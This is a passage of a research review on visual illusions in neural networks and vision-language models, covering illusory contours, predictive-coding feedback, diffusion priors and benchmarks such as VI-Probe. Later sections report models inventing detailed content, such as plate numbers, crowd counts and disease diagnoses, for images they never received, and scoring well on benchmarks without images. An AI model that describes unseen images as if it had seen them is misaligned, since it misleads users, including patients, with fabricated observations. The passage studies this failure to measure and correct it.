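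To separate missing surface information from learned expectations, a researcher would need to vary the input and the training images independently while keeping the decoder the same. Existing studies cover parts of this design, but with different networks and tasks:

| Training images | Full luminance as input | Edges only as input |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | Gomez-Villa and colleagues: illusions in small restoration networks, nearly none in a 17-layer one | Saha and colleagues: a wide range of illusions |
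| Artificial scenes, deliberately altered | Corney and Lotto: contrast with flat scenes, White's illusion only with layered ones | Not run in any of these studies |

Giving Saha and colleagues' autoencoder the full image would not be a fair test, because it could learn to copy its input. The illusions would then vanish for the same uninteresting reason that they nearly vanish in a good denoiser. A better test would train the same decoder to estimate reflectance from the original input and from the full image. Full luminance would restore the surfaces but leave the lighting uncertain, so the illusions should become much weaker if they came from the missing surfaces, but largely remain if they came from uncertainty about lighting.

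A researcher could then change the training images while keeping the input the same. In ordinary scenes, a dark neighbourhood is often a sign of weak light, so a patch there probably reflects more than its luminance suggests. They could render scenes in which dark neighbourhoods usually receive strong light. A network whose illusions came from learned expectations about lighting should show a weaker or even reversed contrast effect, whereas distortions from a fixed edge code should change much less.

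## Illusory contours in networks with feedback or generative inference

In Kanizsa figures and abutting gratings, people see edges where the brightness does not change. Completion seems a natural explanation because these edges are absent from the image, unlike the surfaces whose shade appears to change in lightness illusions. But the border in an abutting grating follows a row of line ends, so a filter that responds to line ends could also detect it without filling in missing content.

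### Feedforward classifiers on abutting gratings

Fan and Zeng (2022) built a large test from such gratings in *Abutting Grating Illusion*. They filled a silhouette with thin parallel lines and the background with the same lines, shifted by half their spacing. No change in brightness marks the outline, so a standard edge detector cannot find it, but people can usually still make out the shape.

The researchers tested 109 networks that other teams had already trained, mostly on ImageNet. The test used 160 silhouettes from 16 categories, with four line directions and six spacings, making 24 conditions. Guessing would score 6.25%, and in each condition most networks scored at or near that. Only five networks exceeded 20% in any condition.

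Fan and Zeng also asked 24 people to classify the images, three for each of eight combinations of line direction and spacing. Most were colleagues of the researchers, who offer the human scores only as a reference. On the easiest silhouettes, all three people scored above 75%, the human average for plain silhouettes. People also struggled with digits 28 pixels wide when the lines were six pixels apart, and the best participant got 58 out of 100 right.

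Three of the five best networks were trained with DeepAugment, a method that distorts training photographs by passing them through other neural networks. In one of them, Fan and Zeng found two early filters that responded strongly to the ends of lines. Vision scientists call this end-stopping, and many models of illusory contours rely on cells that do this. When the line ends were close together, the responses merged into a continuous strip along the illusory border. This network has no feedback, so feature extraction alone can produce a signal along an edge that isn't there.

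But such a signal does not show that the network uses a contour. Fan and Zeng found average activity along the border after a pooling step in all five networks they examined, including an untrained one with random weights. They don't know why DeepAugment helps.

### How much a biologically inspired network improved accuracy

In *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed ICPNet, a network for the same illusion. They trained it on plain handwritten digits, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, and tested it on digits made of gratings. They trained seven standard networks the same way, and most scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. ResNet18 scored exactly 9.80% in 19 of the 24 conditions. A network would get that score by answering "0" every time, because 980 of the 10,000 test images are zeros. The gratings seem to have disrupted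 ResNet18's processing altogether, rather than just hiding the outline.

ICPNet has four stages modelled on successive areas of the visual cortex. Zhang and colleagues added its parts one at a time, so each row below includes everything in the rows above it. The figures are averages of their results over the four line directions.

| Part added | Lines 4, 8 or 12 pixels apart | Lines 6, 10 or 14 pixels apart |
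|---|---|---|
| None (small filters throughout) | 22.7% | 15.6% |
| Larger filters, sized to match brain areas | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Feedback from later stages to earlier ones | 23.5% | 31.5% |
| Input filters at several scales | 17.5% | 90.0% |
| Attention, to combine feedforward and feedback signals | 27.1% | 97.3% |
| A second training task, detecting edges | 51.8% | 94.4% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight ICPNet's average of 89.39% at spacings of 4, 6, 10 and 14. At a spacing of 8, ICPNet scored between 35% and 58%, while Fan and Zeng's participants had averaged 95% to 99%. Feedback helped moderately, but by far the largest gain came from the input filters, which are part of feature extraction. However, Zhang and colleagues never tested those filters without feedback.

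They attribute the uneven results to an intrinsic perceptual bias in the network, but the pixel grid may be a simpler explanation. If background lines six pixels apart fall on rows 0, 6 and 12, the lines inside the digit fall on rows 3, 9 and 15, so the background lines are on even rows and the digit's lines are on odd rows. With a spacing of eight, both sets fall on even rows. ICPNet's input filters move across the image two pixels at a time, so they can respond differently to odd and even rows. At spacings of 6, 10 and 14, the digit and its background could then produce different features, which would make the illusory border an ordinary one. The spacings fall into the same two groups in Fan and Zeng's pictures of early activity in ResNet50, whose first layer also moves in steps of two.

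This explanation is untested, but a researcher could easily check it by keeping the six-pixel spacing and shifting the digit's lines by two pixels instead of three, which puts both sets of lines on even rows. People should still see the digit, but a network that relies on the grid should fail.

### Predictive-coding feedback and the Kanizsa square

With Kanizsa figures, too, a network can give the correct label without using the illusory contour. Gold and colleagues found in 2000 that people judging these shapes rely on the gaps between the discs, where the illusory edges appear. In 2018, Baker and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, relied on the orientation of the discs instead.

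In *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021) built a network that produces an image as well as a label. It follows *predictive coding*, a theory of the brain in which each level predicts the activity of the level below, and prediction errors are used to correct the activity. Each of the network's three encoding layers has a decoder that predicts the layer below, and the lowest decoder predicts the image.

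An ordinary feedforward pass sets the starting activity. The network then updates each layer repeatedly while the input image stays fixed:

$$e_n^{\,t+1} = \beta\,\big[W^f e_{n-1}^{\,t+1}\big]_+ + \lambda\, d_n^{\,t} + (1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n^{\,t} - \alpha\,\nabla \varepsilon_{n-1}^{\,t}.$$

Here eₙ is the activity of layer n, and dₙ is the prediction of that activity from the layer above. The β term adds the signal from the layer below, passed through the feedforward weights W^f, with negative values set to zero. The λ term moves the activity towards the prediction from above. The next term keeps some of the old activity. The α term changes the activity in the direction that reduces ε, the error in the layer's prediction of the layer below.

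Suppose a unit detects edges in the blank gap between two discs. The image has no edge there, so the unit's feedforward signal is 0, but the layer above predicts an activity of 1. With the usual settings of β = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, and without the α term, the unit's activity rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.219 over the first three steps and settles at about 0.33, a weak edge produced by feedback. The α term should tend to remove this edge, because it makes the network's prediction of the image worse.

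Pang and colleagues first trained the network to reconstruct small natural photographs. They then trained it to distinguish real squares from four cut-out discs facing in random directions. Two arrangements appeared only in the final test: discs with all wedges facing inwards, which make people see a square, and discs with all wedges facing outwards, which don't. The probabilities of a "square" answer, averaged over nine trained copies of the predictive-coding network, were:

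| Network | Real square | Random discs | Outward discs | Inward discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward classifier | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Predictive coding, first pass | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Predictive coding, 100 steps | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.201 | 0.478 |

Two larger feedforward networks, with about as many parameters as the full predictive-coding network, also gave nearly zero for the inward discs. In the predictive-coding network, the outward discs reached 0.201 after 100 steps, even though people see no square there. Feedback therefore made the network somewhat more likely to answer "square" for other unfamiliar arrangements too, and only the difference between 0.478 and 0.201 is specific to the illusion.

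The brightness measure is more direct because it uses the reconstructed image. For each side of the expected square, Pang and colleagues took two pixels just inside and two just outside, between the discs, and subtracted the outside brightness from the inside. For light discs, where the square should look darker, they reversed the sign. In a noise-free input image the difference is zero. In the reconstructions of inward discs it was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5 to 10 times the value for random or outward discs. A real square would give 0.3 to 0.6, so the illusory square had roughly 3% to 7% of a real one's contrast.

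Setting λ to zero removed the illusion completely. Setting α to zero strengthened the brightness effect, and raising α weakened it. This fits the idea that expectations in the higher layers cause the illusion and that comparison with the input limits those expectations. But as Pang and colleagues point out, a network without the α term is essentially an ordinary feedback network. The illusion therefore does not depend on the full predictive-coding scheme.

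The brightness effect did depend on the training images. Networks trained only on photographs showed it, while networks trained only on squares and discs treated inward and outward discs alike. Fan and Zeng had concluded that exposure to natural images is not enough, because ImageNet classifiers failed on their gratings. Both results could hold if a network needs both natural images and a task, such as reconstruction, that makes it fill in missing content.

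That process does not require feedback. Saha and Alvarez trained a U-Net, which runs once from input to output, to rebuild surfaces from edges, and it also filled in a Kanizsa square. Pang and colleagues' feedforward networks produced only labels, so they could not show a brightness effect even if something in their features resembled one.

### A prior recovered from a classifier

In *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, Toosi and Miller (2024) looked for completion in a network with no decoder and no training in reconstruction. They used a ResNet50 trained adversarially to classify photographs. Training ordinarily sends the classification error backwards through the network to change its weights, but they kept the weights fixed and used the same backward route to change the network's activity.

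Their procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass. It then computes an error, which is the difference either from the activity the image alone produces or from a target in the last layer. The network sends this error back to the early layers and adds a scaled version to their activity. The process repeats until the activity stops changing.

Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Illusions as Features*, claim that the returning error approximates the gradient of log p(x|y), the direction in which an image x becomes more probable given y. Bayes' theorem splits this gradient into two parts:

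$$\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) + \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The first term on the right points towards images that fit y better, such as ones the classifier would more confidently label "vase". The second points towards images that are more probable in general, so it contains the prior. Training a classifier targets only p(y|x). If the claim is right, a robust classifier has also learned something about p(x) without having to generate images.

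Adversarial training plausibly matters because of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Without it, the quickest way to raise a classifier's score for "vase" may be to add such patterns, so the returning error would look like noise. Adversarial training makes those patterns unreliable for the network, so the error has to change visible edges and shapes instead. The prior that this method recovers therefore depends on the features the encoder has learned. An illusion produced this way would be a completion error, but poor features could also distort the completion.

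When the input was a Kanizsa square, edge-like patterns appeared around the illusory white square over 40 steps. When the input was Rubin's vase, a figure that people can see either as a vase or as two faces in profile, a ResNet50 trained on objects produced vase-like patterns, and one trained on faces produced face-like patterns. The input, architecture and procedure were the same, so the difference must come from training.

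The two networks differed in their tasks as well as their training images. One was trained on ImageNet, which includes vases as a category, while the other learned to classify faces from the VGGFace collection. Training also shaped both the features and any prior they contain. A cleaner comparison would keep the labels the same and change only how often faces and vases appear in training.

### Recreating an illusion in mice without an image

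In a related mouse study that Toosi and Miller cite, Shin and colleagues identified neurons in the visual cortex that respond to illusory contours. When they stimulated those neurons without showing the mouse an image, the activity pattern that the illusion normally causes reappeared.

Because the mouse was shown no image, the rest of the pattern had to come from connections within the brain. The experiment therefore separates completion from visual input better than any experiment that uses a Kanizsa figure. It shows that activating these neurons is enough to start completion, but it can't show what the mouse saw, if anything. A similar experiment in a network would give it a blank image, activate only the units that respond most to the illusion, and check whether the contour response spreads to the other units.

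### Contour completion in diffusion models

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. For a picture x with noise of strength σ, its best estimate of the clean picture is

$$D(x,\sigma) = x + \sigma^2\,\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x),$$

where p_σ is the probability distribution of noisy pictures. The model thus learns directly the kind of gradient that Toosi and Miller recover indirectly from a classifier.

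In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) gave such a model an image of short, separate line segments. Most had random orientations, but some lined up to form a horizontal and a vertical contour. The image was clean, but the researchers set the model to treat it as noisy. The model joined the aligned segments into continuous lines. It assigned a higher probability to the original image than to one with only randomly oriented segments, and a higher probability still to its output with the segments joined.

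To find out how the joining works, Yun and colleagues built a much simpler denoiser. It describes an image as a sum of small edge-like patterns Φ with activities z, and it looks for the activities that minimise

$$E(x,z)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-\Phi z\|^2+\gamma(\sigma)\Big(\|s\circ z\|_1+\tfrac12\, z^{\top}Mz\Big).$$

The first term measures the misfit to the image. The rest is the prior, in which s penalizes each active pattern and M encodes which patterns tend to occur together. The function γ sets the weight of the prior. A researcher can remove part of this prior by setting M to zero, whereas the classifiers and restoration networks discussed earlier have no separate prior to inspect.

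After training on natural scenes, M linked edge units along the same line. As noise increased, the model gave M more weight relative to the image. Geisler and Kersten described this shift towards prior expectations for an ideal observer. The comparison model without M added many false edges to noisy, featureless areas, while the full model suppressed them and kept real contours. At least in these examples, learned expectations about contours prevented more false edges than they caused.

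The links in M connect units within a single layer, so this model completes contours without any signal from a higher layer. But its task is easier than completing a Kanizsa figure, because line segments in the image already mark the contour's path. Yun and colleagues did not test the model on Kanizsa figures or abutting gratings.

### Whether the contours are in the output

Someone who knows where a Kanizsa square should appear may find its edges in a noisy reconstruction. People also see a square in the input figure, so they might see one in a faithful copy of it.

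This objection is hard to dismiss for Toosi and Miller's pictures. Their conference paper shows example images but no outward-facing discs, no measurement of the patterns and none of the results for estimating the prior. Faces and vases are easier to tell apart than a faint edge and noise, but someone still has to judge them by eye. A stronger test would be to have people sort the pictures without knowing which network made each one, or to measure edge strength at fixed positions in inward and outward figures.

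Pang and colleagues measured at fixed positions, averaged over nine networks and included two controls made from the same discs, so the difference cannot come from researchers seeing what they hoped to see. Blurring might produce it, though. When the wedges face inwards, most of each dark disc lies outside the square, so a blurred reconstruction would be darker just outside the square than just inside it. The networks trained only on shapes are evidence against this explanation because they treated inward and outward discs alike, but they may also have reconstructed simple shapes more sharply. Applying an ordinary blur to the same 32-by-32-pixel images would show how much of the 0.02 difference it could explain.

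VGG, a deeper classifier that had never been trained on squares or discs, also showed the brightness effect when feedback was added. The effect faded after some steps, and removing the feedback abolished it. This removal adds little evidence, because α was already zero and the network's activity could no longer change without feedback. The useful result from VGG is the difference between inward discs and the two controls.

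### Human-like biases in generative priors

*Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) avoids the problem of interpreting pictures by using a model's prediction error to measure how improbable an image is. For each of 25 image and video generators, Fukiage calculated the difference in error between an original image and an altered version, then compared these differences with people's ratings of how natural the images looked.

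One set of images used the Thatcher effect. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes an upright face look grotesque, but people hardly notice the change when the whole face is upside down. On a standardised scale, the change reduced people's naturalness ratings by 2.73 for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones. The generators' errors rose by a median of 2.24 for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones. Across 280 pairs of faces, the median correlation between a generator's differences and people's was 0.75.

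The second set contained rendered scenes with a wrong shadow, reflection or direction of light. The median correlation was only 0.33, although the best generator reached 0.64. Both people and generators tolerated a false shadow more when the object had no distinctive direction. But people strongly disliked a reflection whose hue did not quite match its object, while the generators responded weakly. Larger generators were more sensitive to wrong reflections but did not agree with people any better.

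The paired design was essential because errors on single images mostly reflected how complex the image was, and so barely correlated with people's ratings. Removing a shadow could lower the error while making the scene physically wrong. Low error is therefore a poor measure of naturalness unless the two images being compared are closely matched, as the discs were in Pang and colleagues' experiment.

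Some of the agreement might arise because developers may train generators on pictures that people selected or preferred. That cannot explain all of it, because a generator trained only on ImageNet reached a correlation of 0.58 on faces. Fukiage did not test illusory contours, but his method would suit them. A researcher could add a faint real square to inward-facing and outward-facing discs. If a generator has learned to predict a square where people see one, adding the square should raise its error less for the inward-facing discs.

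## Behavioural tests with altered illusions and missing images

Many of the strongest VLMs are available only through an interface that takes a picture and a question and returns text. Researchers can't inspect these models' features, but they can change the picture and check whether the answer changes.

Famous illusions suit this method because a small edit can make the picture contradict what a model has learned about the figure. The textbook answer to a Müller-Lyer figure is that the two lines are equal. Lengthening one line makes that answer wrong but leaves the figure easy to recognise. A model that compares the lines should then answer "different", while a model that recalls the textbook answer should still answer "same".

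Early tests of this kind mostly found that models were recalling familiar illusions. HallusionBench (Guan and colleagues, 2024) includes 72 original illusion images and 72 altered ones. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, answered only 31% of the question pairs in the whole benchmark correctly. Tomer Ullman's *The Illusion-Illusion* reported that VLMs see illusions where there are none. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, by Vo and colleagues, compared 198 original images of six illusions with 198 altered versions. These studies generally attributed the errors to language priors, meaning what the model had learned from text, but they had few ways to rule out other causes.

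### VI-Probe and the illusion multiplier

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called VI-Probe to look for the cause. It covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, with 870 original images. Each original has ten altered versions that introduce a real difference at graded strengths. Both the originals and the altered versions have matched controls without the *inducers*, the elements that cause the illusion, such as fins or surrounding circles.

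Sun and colleagues tested 15 models and asked every question in two opposite forms, such as "Are the lines the same length?" and "Are the lines different in length?" They measured how often the two answers were opposites, as they should be, and how often both were correct. GPT-5 gave opposite answers to 92.32% of pairs, but both answers were correct for only 61.24%. In 31.08% of pairs, its answers were consistent but both wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the same answer to both forms in 46.82% of pairs. Many of its errors therefore come from how it handles the wording of the question, regardless of how it interprets the image.

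The accuracies below count a pair only if both answers are correct, so tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%. To separate the effect of the illusion from the general difficulty of noticing a change, Sun and colleagues defined an *illusion multiplier*:

$$R = \frac{\big|\text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on altered illusions}\big|}{\big|\text{accuracy on original controls} - \text{accuracy on altered controls}\big| + 0.001}.$$

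The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45% on the illusions and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls, so

$$R = \frac{91.72 - 4.45}{96.55 - 52.24} = \frac{87.27}{44.31} \approx 1.97.$$

Altering the figure reduced GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much with the inducers present as without them. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell by 40.38 points with the inducers and 39.80 without, a ratio (R) of 1.01. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fell by 8.34 points with them and 63.76 without, a ratio of 0.13.

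Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as memory overriding vision, a value near 1 as competition between the two, and a value well below 1 as weak vision. But a ratio of falls in accuracy can also be low because the model had little accuracy to lose. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, scored only 22.41% on the original illusions. The formula also ignores whether accuracy rose or fell. In the supplement, Sun and colleagues report an R of 1.15 for the older GPT-4o-mini, which would suggest that memory interfered slightly, but the model's accuracy on size illusions rose from 19.83% to 66.94% when the figures were altered.

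### Whether the models registered the change

The same scores can be used to check more directly whether a model's answers depend on a figure having been altered. If they don't, a model that gives the textbook answer to 90% of the originals will also give it to 90% of the altered figures, where that answer is wrong, so it can be right about at most 10% of them. Its scores on the original and altered figures therefore cannot add up to more than 100%.

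| Model | Illusions: original + altered | Total | Controls: original + altered | Total | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 + 4.5 | 96.2 | 96.6 + 52.2 | 148.8 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 + 27.6 | 95.5 | 89.0 + 49.2 | 138.1 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 + 50.7 | 96.2 | 83.8 + 61.6 | 145.3 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 + 14.1 | 36.5 | 74.5 + 10.7 | 85.2 | 0.13 |

Every model except Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a total above 100 on the controls, so nearly all could detect at least some real differences. None of the 15 had a total above 100 on the illusions, where the highest was 96.9, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

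This undermines part of the comparison between models. Sun and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 as relying on the current input over memory because it judged half of the altered illusions correctly. But its total is the same as GPT-5's, so it may just answer "different" more often. When totals are nearly equal, the fall on illusions and the numerator of R both depend mostly on how often a model answers "same".

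The totals are averages, so some successes don't show up in them. Qwen3-VL-235B was right about all the original Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. It was also right about 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer figures, but none of the altered Ebbinghaus ones.

GPT-5 detected about half of the changes in the controls and almost none in the illusions. Recall of the textbook answer would explain this, and the error would then be a completion error. However, the controls show only that GPT-5 can detect a difference when the inducers are absent. The fins and circles may disturb the features so much that it no longer can, which would be an extraction error. GPT-5 may also answer "same" whenever it is unsure, whether or not the figure is famous. For 25 of the 27 illusions, the textbook answer is that things are equal, straight, parallel or aligned, so this habit would produce the same answers as recall.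 Replacing the famous inducers with unfamiliar clutter would help to distinguish recall from the habit, because the model would have no textbook answer to recall.

The results for the graded changes are hard to interpret. GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from 70% to 25% as the change grew stronger. Poor vision or a habit of answering "same" could explain why a model misses changes in plain figures, but a larger difference between two plain lines should be easier to see. Sun and colleagues also describe a constant gap of about 62 points between GPT-5's control and illusion scores, but if the illusion score stayed between 0% and 5%, as they report, the gap must have shrunk from at least 65 points to at most 25.

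### The instruction to ignore prior knowledge

For the size illusions, Sun and colleagues also told the models to set aside world knowledge and compare the targets using only what was visible. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on altered figures but fell by 84 on originals. The researchers concluded that the instruction suppresses memory and that GPT-5 can see the change once memory is suppressed.

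A change of default from "same" to "different" would produce the same pattern without any improvement in vision. The supplement contains the figures needed to check this:

| GPT-5, size illusions | Original | Altered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusions, ordinary prompt | 98.35% | 1.98% | 100.3 |
| Illusions, added instruction | 14.05% | 65.95% | 80.0 |
| Controls, ordinary prompt | 100.00% | 59.92% | 159.9 |
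| Controls, added instruction | 100.00% | 65.37% | 165.4 |

GPT-5 did not switch its default answer for all pictures, because it would then have called the equal lines in the original controls different, and it got every one of those right. It may have switched its default only for pictures with inducers. The total for the illusions fell from 100 to 80, so the instruction produced no overall sign that GPT-5 could tell altered figures from originals.

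A third explanation is the wording of the instruction, which begins "Base your judgment exclusively on direct visual perception of the image". This could lead a model to report how the figure looks, and the lines of an original Müller-Lyer figure look unequal to people. Equal lines without fins look equal, which would explain the perfect score on the original controls.

### Newer models and the difference between "is" and "looks"

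*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested this difference in wording on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, including versions with the inducers reversed or removed, and collected 460,800 answers. Each model ran both with and without "thinking" (reasoning before it answers).

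When asked which line is *actually* longer, or an equivalent question, the models gave the illusion answer in at most 13% of cases, and Sonnet did so in less than 1%. When asked which line *looks* longer, they gave the illusion answer again. Even when the prompt stated that the lines were equal and asked which looked longer "even so", they gave it in 71% to 89% of cases.

That last wording encourages the model to name one of the lines, so Watanabe also counted how often the line it named was the one that looks longer to people. Reversing the inducers moves the illusion to the other line, so a model with only a bias towards answering "top" would score 50%. Sonnet with thinking scored 85%, and Haiku without thinking scored 55%. Sonnet's answers therefore depended on the inducers. The inducers might have distorted the model's measurement of the lines, or the model might have detected which way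 the fins point and applied a rule it learned from text about which line people find longer. Watanabe acknowledges that his data cannot distinguish an illusion in the model from learned descriptions of how such figures look.

Recognising some figures was enough for the models to report an illusion. Watanabe's control for the Kanizsa triangle has its discs facing outwards, as in the experiment by Pang and colleagues, and people see no triangle in it. The models reported one in 90% to 100% of cases. They also described controls for two motion illusions as moving or shimmering, although these lacked the features that produce the effect. This repeats Ullman's finding in much newer models.

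These results do not settle whether VI-Probe's main finding still holds, because Watanabe did not test whether the models notice a real 10% difference inside a famous illusion. He included such differences only in figures without inducers. The models detected them in 99% or 100% of cases in three of his four settings, and in 77% in the fourth, Haiku without thinking. Failure to see a plain 10% difference is therefore a less likely explanation for these models than it was for GPT-5.

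Zha and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on altered illusions as an entry in a 2026 competition. It scored 90.48% on 630 images, where a model that ignored the alterations would score about 50%. But it had a lot of help from image processing and prompting. For size illusions, a program isolated the targets, mirrored one half of the picture and laid it over the other half. Any difference then showed up as a ring around the edge, so the model only had to look for the ring. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the prompt deliberately shifted the default by telling the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic. The high score shows that the right processing can recover the difference from the image, but it doesn't show what the model does with the original picture.

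### Questions about pictures that are missing

VI-Probe also includes figures that contain only the inducers. For the Ebbinghaus illusion, Sun and colleagues showed the models the surrounding circles without the two targets and asked whether the targets were the same size. GPT-5 always answered yes, while the Claude and Qwen models never did. The models could answer only yes or no, so GPT-5 had no simple way to object that the targets were missing, but it still affirmed that two discs absent from the picture were the same size.

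The most extreme version of this test removes the entire image. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions, such as what number appears on a licence plate, in 20 categories and sent them to models without any images. They counted a reply as a mirage, meaning a description of an image the model never received, if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. Every leading model they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

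The invented details were often precise. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas plate number in answer to one question and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd in answer to another. When Asadi and colleagues asked it for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, it named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than healthy results. The prompts in this test falsely stated that one image was attached, so the model had some reason to answer as if it had one.

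Other work suggests that the behaviour is widespread. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs with pictures that were relevant to the question, unrelated to it, blank or noisy, and measured mirage rates from 57.3% to 75.0%. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested cases between a full image and none by gradually blurring medical images or adding noise. At the level of damage where its performance broke down, MedGemma, a medical VLM, still answered every question about skin lesions and got about 64% of them wrong. It answered fewer questions about photographs of the retina, 16% when the images were blurred and 65% when they were noisy.

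### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also found that models do well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the *mirage score*. On average, the four models they tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. The scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

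For GPT-5.1, the published counts give the following accuracies. The last two columns show the effect of a cleaning method described below.

| Benchmark | No images | With images | Questions left after cleaning | With images, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy, 1,042 questions) | 43.8% | 61.5% | 240 | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine, 2,000) | 43.9% | 65.5% | 514 | 41.1% |
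| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects, 1,730) | 47.9% | 76.0% | 428 | 67.1% |

The mirage score includes lucky guesses. The first two benchmarks have five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%, about a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained another 36.7 points with them, which contradicts their statement that the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added in every case. The general result still holds, since 44% is well above guessing, but the images contribute more than the headline figure suggests.

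### Why a model told to guess does worse

For the third finding, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with an extra sentence stating that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the extra sentence in 23 of 30 subjects, lower in five and the same in two.

Neither input contains a picture, so the difference must come from how the model uses the text. Asadi and colleagues propose that the model has two modes. When it is told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question's explicit content. When it proceeds as if an image existed, it also draws on hidden patterns in how people write benchmark questions and answers.

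A more specific possibility is that a model memorised benchmark questions during training, since the benchmarks are public. A prompt that looks like the usual test could then trigger the learned answer more readily than one with an unusual sentence about a missing image. Consistent with this, naming the benchmark in the prompt increased Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. However, the comparison with guessing covers only one model, and the extra sentence also asked for a written reason, which could itself have changed the answers.

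This result matters for benchmark design because researchers often ask a model to guess without the image and discard the questions it gets right. If the model gets fewer questions right when guessing than in a mirage, many questions it can answer without the image will stay in the test.

### Removing questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues instead propose *B-Clean*, which first tests every model under comparison on the full benchmark without images and without telling them the images are missing. It removes each question that at least one model answers correctly, then tests all the models on the rest with the images restored. With GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

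Much of that removal would happen by chance. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would answer correctly on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). B-Clean therefore discards many questions that require the image.

Its results are also hard to interpret as a measure of vision. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. One possible reason is that the cleaning kept only questions that every model answered wrongly without the image, so a model that repeats its blind answer when it gets the image will always be wrong. With only 240 questions, the shortfall could also be chance. Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores are only useful for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

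### Mirage as a guess about the missing image

Asadi and colleagues left the mechanism open. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026) traces it to how VLMs learn, based on two propositions.

The first concerns how much a model gains from looking at the image during training. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The standard training loss penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The best model that uses the image has an average loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question and image are known. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(A | Q). The difference between them is

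$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. Take a yes/no question whose answer is "no" nine times out of ten, and suppose the image always settles it. Ignoring the image then costs 0.47 bits per question. If the wording makes the answer 99% predictable, ignoring the image costs only 0.08 bits. On such questions, training gives the model little reason to look.

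The second proposition concerns inputs that training never includes. Ordinary training data pair each question with its own image, so the loss does not depend on what the model does when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that it has learned to expect with such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \text{no image}) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat p(v \mid q)\,dv \;\approx\; p(a \mid q, v^{*}).$$

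Here $\hat p(v \mid q)$ is the learned probability of image v given the question q, and v* is the most likely image. Statisticians call this *imputation*, the replacement of a missing value with an estimate. If people mostly keep and share medical images that show something wrong, the most likely image will show disease, and so will the mirage.

The first half of this proposition is a fact about the loss. The imputation is an assumption, and the final approximation holds only if the model assigns one kind of image a much higher probability than any other. Gemini-3-Pro's diagnoses varied between repetitions, which fits an average over many images better than a single most likely image. The tendency to diagnose disease may also have a simpler cause, since asking for a "final diagnosis" suggests that there is something to diagnose.

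Ahmed and colleagues put 4,751 questions to five models without images to show that questions often give away their answers. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. An appendix weakens this figure considerably. On multiple-choice questions the share was 61.0%, but five models guessing at random would have reached 69.9%. On yes/no questions it was 86.2%, against 96.9% for guessing. The 17.5% share on open-ended questions is more informative because those questions have no options to guess from.

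How much the images helped also varied widely. They raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on questions about scanned documents, but by only about one point on the medical questions in MedXpertQA-MM. The first proposition implies that training on questions like these medical ones would do much less to make a model use the image than training on questions like the document ones.

### Training a model to decline

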